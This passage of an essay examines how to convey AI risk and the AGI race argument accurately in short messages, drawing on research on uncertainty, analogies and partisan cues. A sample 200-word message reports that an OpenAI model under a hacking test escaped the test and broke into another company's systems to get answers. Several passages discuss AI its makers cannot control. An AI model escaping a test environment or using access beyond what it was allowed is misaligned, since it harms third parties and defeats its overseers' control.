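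*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that stories about an AGI arms race serve the whole industry by justifying huge investments and helping companies shape their own regulation, even though people still doubt whether and when AGI is feasible. One of its examples is Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project that shares its name with a science fiction franchise. The argument explains well why companies might like the story, but doubts about feasibility look weaker at the end of 2026 than they did in August 2025.

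Vividness doesn't always backfire. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had worked at OpenAI, told Fortune that his first reaction to Aschenbrenner's essay was "Oh man, another one", but after reading it he thought it was the document that would make "some general or national security person" demand action. Unfamiliarity seems to be the problem with a general audience. The Hugging Face incident was as strange as many invented scenarios, but it had happened, and conservatives in the summer's focus groups took it seriously. The criticism is therefore fair when applied to invented details and speakers with a stake in the matter, but much less fair when applied to vivid language itself.

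### A party or tribal badge

Many people decide what to think about a new issue by looking at who supports it. If only one party warns about an intelligence explosion, the other party's voters may reject the warnings without considering the argument.

Climate change shows how this can happen. In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), Merkley and Stecula compared decades of news coverage with polls. They argue that Republican voters became more sceptical partly because they kept hearing prominent Democrats champion the issue, which could have this effect without anyone telling them that the science was wrong.

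An early version of this reaction came in 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists. Transformer reports that conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded advocacy group American Edge Project, claimed that Chinese propaganda was trying to turn Americans against data centres and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it". These attacks linked AI safety with both the left and a foreign rival, which gives Republicans who share Sanders's fears two reasons to keep quiet about them.

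But voters haven't divided this way yet. Majorities in both parties think AI is moving too fast, and even President Trump has accepted guardrails in principle. Competition with China divides the parties more, so the winner-takes-all message could help divide people over other AI issues.

Specialists have gone further in sorting people into camps. Understanding AI's reporter described a conference full of "AGI-pilled" people, and placed sceptics who consider AI practically useless at the opposite extreme. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a Marine Corps University article calling for the "Free World" to win the AGI race, invites readers to consider "which AI camp or tribe" they belong to. Axios's 2024 summary of Aschenbrenner's predictions followed them with a "reality check" that began with his roots in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned about AI. Membership of a movement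 may be a useful clue to someone's biases, but it has no bearing on whether there will be enough electricity. Some of his old allies also judged him by membership, and a former OpenAI researcher told Fortune that some people worried about existential risk "basically think he sold out".

AI insiders already treat their views on the intelligence explosion as signs of which group they belong to. The public doesn't seem to, and whether it starts to may depend more on which politicians take up the warning than on how campaigners word it.

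### Caution can mislead too

Trying to avoid these problems by sounding moderate, with late dates, small probabilities and no drama, would have left audiences badly informed over the past two years.

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they passed that by July. Todd was more optimistic about AI's abilities than most, but he too had guessed low. He predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they had reached 94 percent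 by September.

One possible reason careful people were so wrong about AI timelines is that early dates sound foolish. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, looked back at Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 forecast, which compared AI with the computing power of the brain. The reader had once suspected that forecasters chose early dates because they hoped to live to see AGI, but now thought the bias had run the other way, towards dates that were too late. Social pressure might explain this, though the reader admitted that the idea was "worryingly difficult to properly falsify".

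Todd's results don't show that every bold prediction was right. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and *AI 2027*'s measurable predictions for 2025 were well ahead of what happened. Revenue and mathematics scores also can't show whether AI will keep accelerating its own development. And almost any cautious forecaster will look bad after a period of unexpectedly fast progress, but would have looked better after a slow one. Still, the recent record gives speakers no reason to assume that a forecast with a later date is always more responsible.

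Failing to warn of a danger can also reduce trust. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger et al., 2015) found that Americans trusted the National Weather Service less if they thought it issued too many false tornado warnings, and also if they thought it had failed to warn of real tornadoes. A campaigner who tries to seem reasonable by saying that superintelligence is decades away could lose trust in the second way if it arrived sooner.

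In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares defends bluntness by arguing that listeners take their cue from how a speaker behaves. In his view, speakers who mention extinction apologetically, or hide it behind a smaller worry, teach the audience that it is an embarrassing thing to believe. He expects them to get a better hearing if they state it plainly, as a sensible concern that many scientists share. He also thinks that officials can't respond to a danger if everyone who briefs them leaves it out.

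His evidence is mostly his own experience, and people who dislike his message may not tell him. Courage also doesn't make a claim accurate. Someone who believes there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe would mislead people by telling them that everyone will die. Talking only about jobs would also mislead them. So would calling the risk "small" to avoid sounding alarming, since few people would board a plane with a 10 percent chance of crashing.

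## How can the argument be told briefly without distorting it?

A speaker can explain the race argument accurately in 60 words, but the result is less exciting than the usual version because it can't present it as certain that AI will run out of control or promise that the winner takes everything. Research on communication suggests that admitting uncertainty reduces trust less than many speakers fear, especially when they express the uncertainty in numbers. Nobody has tested the rewritten messages below, so their advantages are only predictions.

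### A typical message

This 60-word example is made up, but its claims are common in talk about AI:

> AI will soon start improving itself, and within months it will be smarter than all of humanity. China is already racing to get there first. The winner will rule the world, and anyone who slows down will lose. No company can risk stopping, even for safety. If we don't act now, machines will escape our control and kill us all.

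A listener has to accept a lot that the speaker never argues for:

| Words in the message | What the listener has to assume | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| "AI will soon start improving itself" | AI will do the research alone and hasn't begun | AI already helps people do AI research and seems to speed it up |
| "within months it will be smarter than all of humanity" | The speed-up will feed on itself and extend to every skill | Nobody knows yet |
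| "China is already racing to get there first" | The Chinese government is trying to build superintelligence | Chinese companies compete hard, but the government's published plans have other priorities |
| "Whoever wins will rule the world" | The lead will last and the winner will control the AI | Experts disagree about both |
| "whoever slows down will lose" | Rivals will carry on, and no law or treaty can stop them | At most, this applies to a long slowdown by one company or country alone |
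| "No company can afford to stop, even for safety" | Competition rules out any pause | Anthropic and OpenAI both paused training in 2026 |
| "machines will escape our control and kill us all" | Disaster is certain unless people take some unnamed action | Most AI researchers put the chance far below certainty |

The message also contradicts itself, because nobody can rule the world if machines kill everyone. Listeners can resolve the contradiction by believing whichever half suits them.

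### The same length, rewritten

> AI companies now use AI to help build better AI. That could produce AI that its makers can't control, though nobody knows how likely this is. A company that stops alone may fall behind, so none stops for long. A US law could slow every American company at once, but slowing China's companies too would take an agreement that both the US and China can check.

The new opening describes something people are already doing, so listeners can see that people could do it differently. It loses the eerie picture of a machine that improves itself. That loss may be small, since Hou and colleagues found that describing AI in human terms barely changed readers' views, although they didn't test this phrase.

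Removing "within months" and "kill us all" reduces the argument's persuasive force much more. The rewrite has no deadline and a vaguer threat, and frightening messages persuade people on average. However, it names two remedies, which the original lacked.

The phrase "its makers can't control" replaces the claim that the winner will rule the world. It implies that coming first might not protect anyone, which removes a reason to hurry but also a reason to pay attention. "None stops for long" is less dramatic than "no company can afford to stop", but listeners who have heard about Anthropic's delay won't find it false.

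The argument now mentions China last, as a country whose companies a deal would have to cover. Of all the changes, this one may lose the most support in Washington. Samm Sacks, the China specialist, told Transformer that people there can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". But leading with China may bring a bigger subsidy for the race instead of a deal.

### Admitting uncertainty

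Saying "Nobody knows how likely this is" is honest, but there may be better ways to admit doubt. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) compared several. In one experiment, people read a figure such as the number of unemployed people in Britain, 1,484,000. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others read that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

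Across four online experiments with 4,249 people, expressing uncertainty as a numerical range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while expressing it in a vague sentence lowered trust by 0.55. The range barely changed trust in the source (0.03), but the sentence reduced it by 0.21. When the researchers put a range into a live BBC News article, they found no measurable loss of trust in the figure or the statisticians.

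Single words convey uncertainty poorly. Adding "an estimated" before "116,000" did not make readers think the figure was less certain. Listeners may likewise ignore the "could" in the rewritten message. People also interpret words such as "likely" in different ways, and often not as the speaker intended, as *Words or Numbers?* (2025) confirms.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same pattern with forecasts, which everyone knows are uncertain. One experiment showed 2,309 people in Britain current or projected COVID-19 deaths. The other, with 10,519 people in 12 countries, used current hospital figures and also found that a range did little harm.

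These results support using numbers if the speaker has any. The ranges in the experiments came from data, whereas a range for the chance of losing control of AI would be mostly opinion. Making one up to sound precise would be worse than admitting ignorance. With more time, a speaker can quote actual forecasts and say whose they are.

### Two hundred words

> This year, OpenAI was testing how well its AI could hack. The AI escaped the test and broke into another company's computers to find the answers, which nobody had asked it to do. AI companies now use AI to help build better AI. Outside testers estimate that this has helped one company, Anthropic, roughly double its pace. Two researchers recently estimated the chance of this snowballing into AI better than any human expert before 2029. One put it at about 20 percent and the other at over 50 percent, and both thought that high enough to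 need a serious plan. If nobody could control such AI, building it first wouldn't protect anyone. Any company that stops alone for long may lose customers and investors to its rivals. Anthropic is delaying its next model, but has promised only six weeks. A law could slow every American company at once, so none would fall behind the others. Chinese companies build powerful AI too, so slowing them would take an agreement between the American and Chinese governments. During the Cold War, America and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections of their nuclear weapons despite deep distrust. AI would be harder to inspect, but inspectors could start with the specialised chips it needs.

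Quoting Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts instead of saying "nobody knows" creates new problems. According to *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification*, several studies found that people treat the upper end of a range as the most reliable figure, so some readers will remember only "over 50 percent". The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* recommends giving a central estimate as well. But two people's opinions have no meaningful centre, and an average of 35 percent would look like a research finding.

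People also tend to react badly when experts disagree. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, describe a study in which conflicting messages about red meat and cancer reduced trust in scientists. The next sentence in the message therefore reports what the two researchers agree on. This makes the forecasts less dramatic, but readers learn that they can support a plan without knowing who is right.

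The opening story takes up 33 words and could lead readers to think that better computer security would solve the problem. It is still worth including because, without it, "AI that nobody could control" sounds like something from a film.

### Bombs, inspectors and the ozone layer

A good comparison lets people draw correct conclusions about something unfamiliar from something they know. Raimi, Stern and Maki (2017) take this standard, among others, from cognitive psychology in *The Promise and Limitations of Using Analogies to Improve Decision-Relevant Understanding*. It helps explain why "a nuclear arms race" is a risky phrase. Most people know that America built thousands of warheads, deterred its enemy and survived, so they may well conclude that it should do the same with AI. But the comparison hides the danger that the speaker most wants to explain, which is that AI, unlike a warhead,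 can act by itself.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works and found that researchers tend to reject "arms race" as a label for AI competition as a whole, because AI has uses throughout the economy. But they think military uses of AI could start an arms race.

Nuclear arms control is a more useful comparison because it shows that enemies can check each other's promises. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than 50 years of international monitoring and over a dozen agreements that required it. The comparison misleads if listeners think AI would be as easy to check. Hatz points out that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that nothing in the nuclear field quite resembles the release of a trained model's weights. The 200-word message therefore includes the caveat that AI would be harder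 to inspect.

Hatz also describes a failure that officials should know about. After the Second World War, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China may respond the same way to a freeze that preserves an American lead.

The ozone treaty is a more hopeful example. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The Center for Humane Technology, an American nonprofit that criticises the tech industry, devoted a podcast episode to the treaty's lessons for AI. *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) credits the treaty's binding deadlines, trade sanctions against countries that stayed out, and a fund that helped poorer countries comply. Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with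 Lessons for Cyberspace* explains that the effort began modestly, two years before the protocol, with a framework agreement that required cooperation but no direct action.

The Montreal Protocol is a good answer to someone who says that countries never cooperate against a shared danger, but it is a poor guide to how hard an AI deal would be. Ozone-destroying chemicals offered no military advantage comparable to AI's, and the companies that made them had other products to sell. *The success and failure of the Montreal Protocol* contrasts these companies with fossil fuel companies, which would have little left without their main product and so resist change much more. OpenAI and Anthropic look more like the fossil fuel companies, although they could still sell their existing models during a slowdown.

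Comparisons are unlikely to persuade people much. Raimi and colleagues gave people passages of about 350 words that compared climate change to a disease, preparing a house for disaster or a court trial. None improved readers' knowledge of climate facts. The disease comparison slightly helped people, especially conservatives, recognise some features of the problem. A speaker with 60 words should probably leave comparisons out, because each one needs a qualification that takes more words.

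### Making the danger feel personal

Campaigners often try to make a distant danger feel close by asking people to imagine it in their own lives. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on this approach. Both used a program, also called the As-If Machine, that asks people about their lives, writes the start of a story about them and suggests phrases as they continue it. In one experiment, people wrote about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the other, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their day. The researchers compared these writers with people who read a prepared story on the same subject and people who used the program to write about something unrelated.

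| Effect of writing the personal story, in standard deviations | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite security (894 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling close to the issue, compared with reading a story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Feeling close to the issue, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy, compared with reading a story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for the policy, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

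Both stories made the risks feel closer, but only the satellite story changed policy views strongly. The researchers' best explanation is that science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage, so fewer people had settled opinions about satellites. AI is now constantly in the news, so a personal story might do little to change views on AI in general. It might change views more on a subject that few people have considered, such as inspecting data centres.

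Some participants complained that the satellite story was "a bit too doomsday to be believable", and others focused on their own predicament rather than the policy. The researchers asked about opinions right afterwards, so the changes may not have lasted.

In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 1,654 American parents in an experiment on climate change. Some read a factual report on two possible futures, one with strong climate policies and one without. Others read the same content as an AI-written letter from a person living in 2050, or from their own child in that year. Both letters increased empathy with people in 2050, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policies or on donations to charity. The letters also made the good future seem less likely, which may have cancelled out the benefit of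 the empathy.

Fewer parents read both parts of the letters than of the report, and the main analysis excluded parents who hadn't read both parts, so the groups may have differed in more than what they read. Still, neither team's results justify spending much of a short message on the reader's own family. The 200-word version uses its last two paragraphs to explain how a slowdown could work, so it doesn't show readers how the danger would affect their own lives.

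### A version for officials

Officials have to defend a decision to people who will look for mistakes, so they need the range, the objection and a specific request:

> AI is already speeding up AI research. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates that Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as it did before late 2025, and considers 1.3 to 3 times plausible. Nobody yet knows whether the acceleration will continue. A company that delays alone may lose business to its competitors. A federal rule would remove that disadvantage among American companies but wouldn't bind Chinese ones. China's published plans show no state drive for superintelligence, though a secret one is possible. A lead over China wouldn't protect the United States from an American system that its developers couldn't control. Congress could require developers to report serious incidents and measure how much AI speeds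 up their research. The administration could begin talks with China on how each side would verify limits on computing power. Neither step would require American companies to slow down first.

This version gives a central estimate with a range, as advised. It is easier to forget because it leaves out the hacking story. The sentence on China gives a hawkish official the strongest objection to the argument, but an official who first hears that objection from an opponent may stop trusting the speaker. The version's last sentence makes the request easier to grant, but it also lets an official do something small and consider the problem dealt with. That is a serious drawback if the speaker thinks a slowdown is urgent.

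### Testing whether people understood

Someone can agree with a message they have misunderstood. A person who reads the original example and then supports "urgent action on AI" might want a treaty or a crash programme. Testers should therefore ask people to explain the argument in their own words:

| Question | A good answer | A misunderstanding to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Who is racing? | AI companies, including Chinese ones | The American and Chinese governments, or the AI itself |
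| Why doesn't one of them stop alone? | It could lose business to rivals that carry on | Its leaders are greedy or don't care |
| What remains uncertain? | Whether AI will get out of its makers' control | Nothing, or whether companies use AI in research at all |
| Would America be safe if it built such AI first? | Not if it couldn't control it | Yes |

The last question matters because it shows what people infer from the message. Testers should ask for policy opinions first, so that the quiz doesn't influence them, and then hide the message before the quiz. Scorers shouldn't know which message each respondent read.

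If a campaign discards people who fail such a quiz, a confusing message can look better than it is, because the test ignores the people it confused. The campaign's real audience also includes people who skim. Raimi and colleagues removed 47 of 400 people for failing to identify the comparison they had read, and a disproportionate number of those had read the court trial passage. Hou and colleagues kept only people who answered at least seven of nine reading questions correctly, which reduced 900 responses to 815. That makes sense for researchers who want to know how a text affects people who have read it properly.

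Cheap interviews should come before a large experiment. If one reader in five misunderstands a message in the same way, 20 interviews have about a 99 percent chance of including at least one such reader. Finding out which of two messages persuades more people does require an experiment, usually a much larger one than campaigners expect.

Suppose 50 percent of people support a slowdown after reading one message and 55 percent after reading another. The number of people each group needs is approximately

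n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two levels of support, 0.50 and 0.55. The 1.96 sets the usual 5 percent risk of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives the experiment an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The result is 7.84 × 0.4975 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,560, so testers should plan for about 1,600 people per group. Comparing the original message, the rewrite and no message would take 4,800 people. If only half of the participants were likely to answer a follow-up survey, testers would need to start with 9,600.

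Larger differences take far fewer people to detect, about 390 per group for a ten-point gap. Ashkinaze and colleagues aimed for 300 per group, enough to reliably detect a gap of 11 or 12 points on a yes-or-no question that about half of people answer yes. A campaign that tests two leaflets on 300 people each and finds no difference has therefore not shown that they work equally well.

### May a communicator choose the more persuasive frame?

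Every short message leaves something out, so speakers have to choose a frame. This is difficult when the most persuasive frame isn't the most accurate. According to *Communicating uncertainty in seasonal and interannual climate forecasts in Europe*, people supported climate action more when the uncertainty was about when the effects would come than when it was about how probable they were. This suggests that a campaigner would be more persuasive saying that losing control of AI is "a question of when, not if", even though nobody knows whether it will happen.

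The best defence of exaggerating is that the stakes are enormous. If a small exaggeration helped pass a law that prevented a catastrophe, few people would object. Opponents of regulation also exaggerate, and a scrupulous speaker could lose to them.

However, people who want America to win the race can make the same argument. They too believe that the future of the world is at stake, so if a good cause justifies misleading the public, they may do it as well. Exaggeration can also backfire. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* describes an experiment on announcements about COVID-19 vaccines and concludes that unwarranted certainty can help at first but do damage in the long run. Gretton and Mastroianni report that when the vaccines in the experiment turned out to be less effective than announced, trust in the government's representative fell less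 among people who had heard about the uncertainty from the start.

Respect for the audience also matters. Raimi and colleagues argue that informing people's decisions doesn't mean bringing them into line with a particular policy, since informed people can still disagree. In medical ethics, *Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness* similarly holds that doctors should tell people about ambiguity even if they dislike it, because more may be at stake than short-term unpleasantness. A voter deciding whether to slow down AI has at least as strong a claim to the facts as a patient does, because the voter's decision also affects everyone else.

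A reasonable rule is that speakers may choose the most persuasive of several accurate frames, but not one that works by leaving people with a false belief. They may open with the Hugging Face incident because it holds attention, or talk to parents about chatbots, as long as they are open about wanting a slowdown. But they should not win senators' attention by implying that the Chinese government has announced a race to superintelligence.

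Testers can also check for this by asking people's opinion after they read a message, then telling them the main facts it left out and asking again. If support for a slowdown fell from 60 to 45 percent, a quarter of the original support would have depended on people not knowing those facts.
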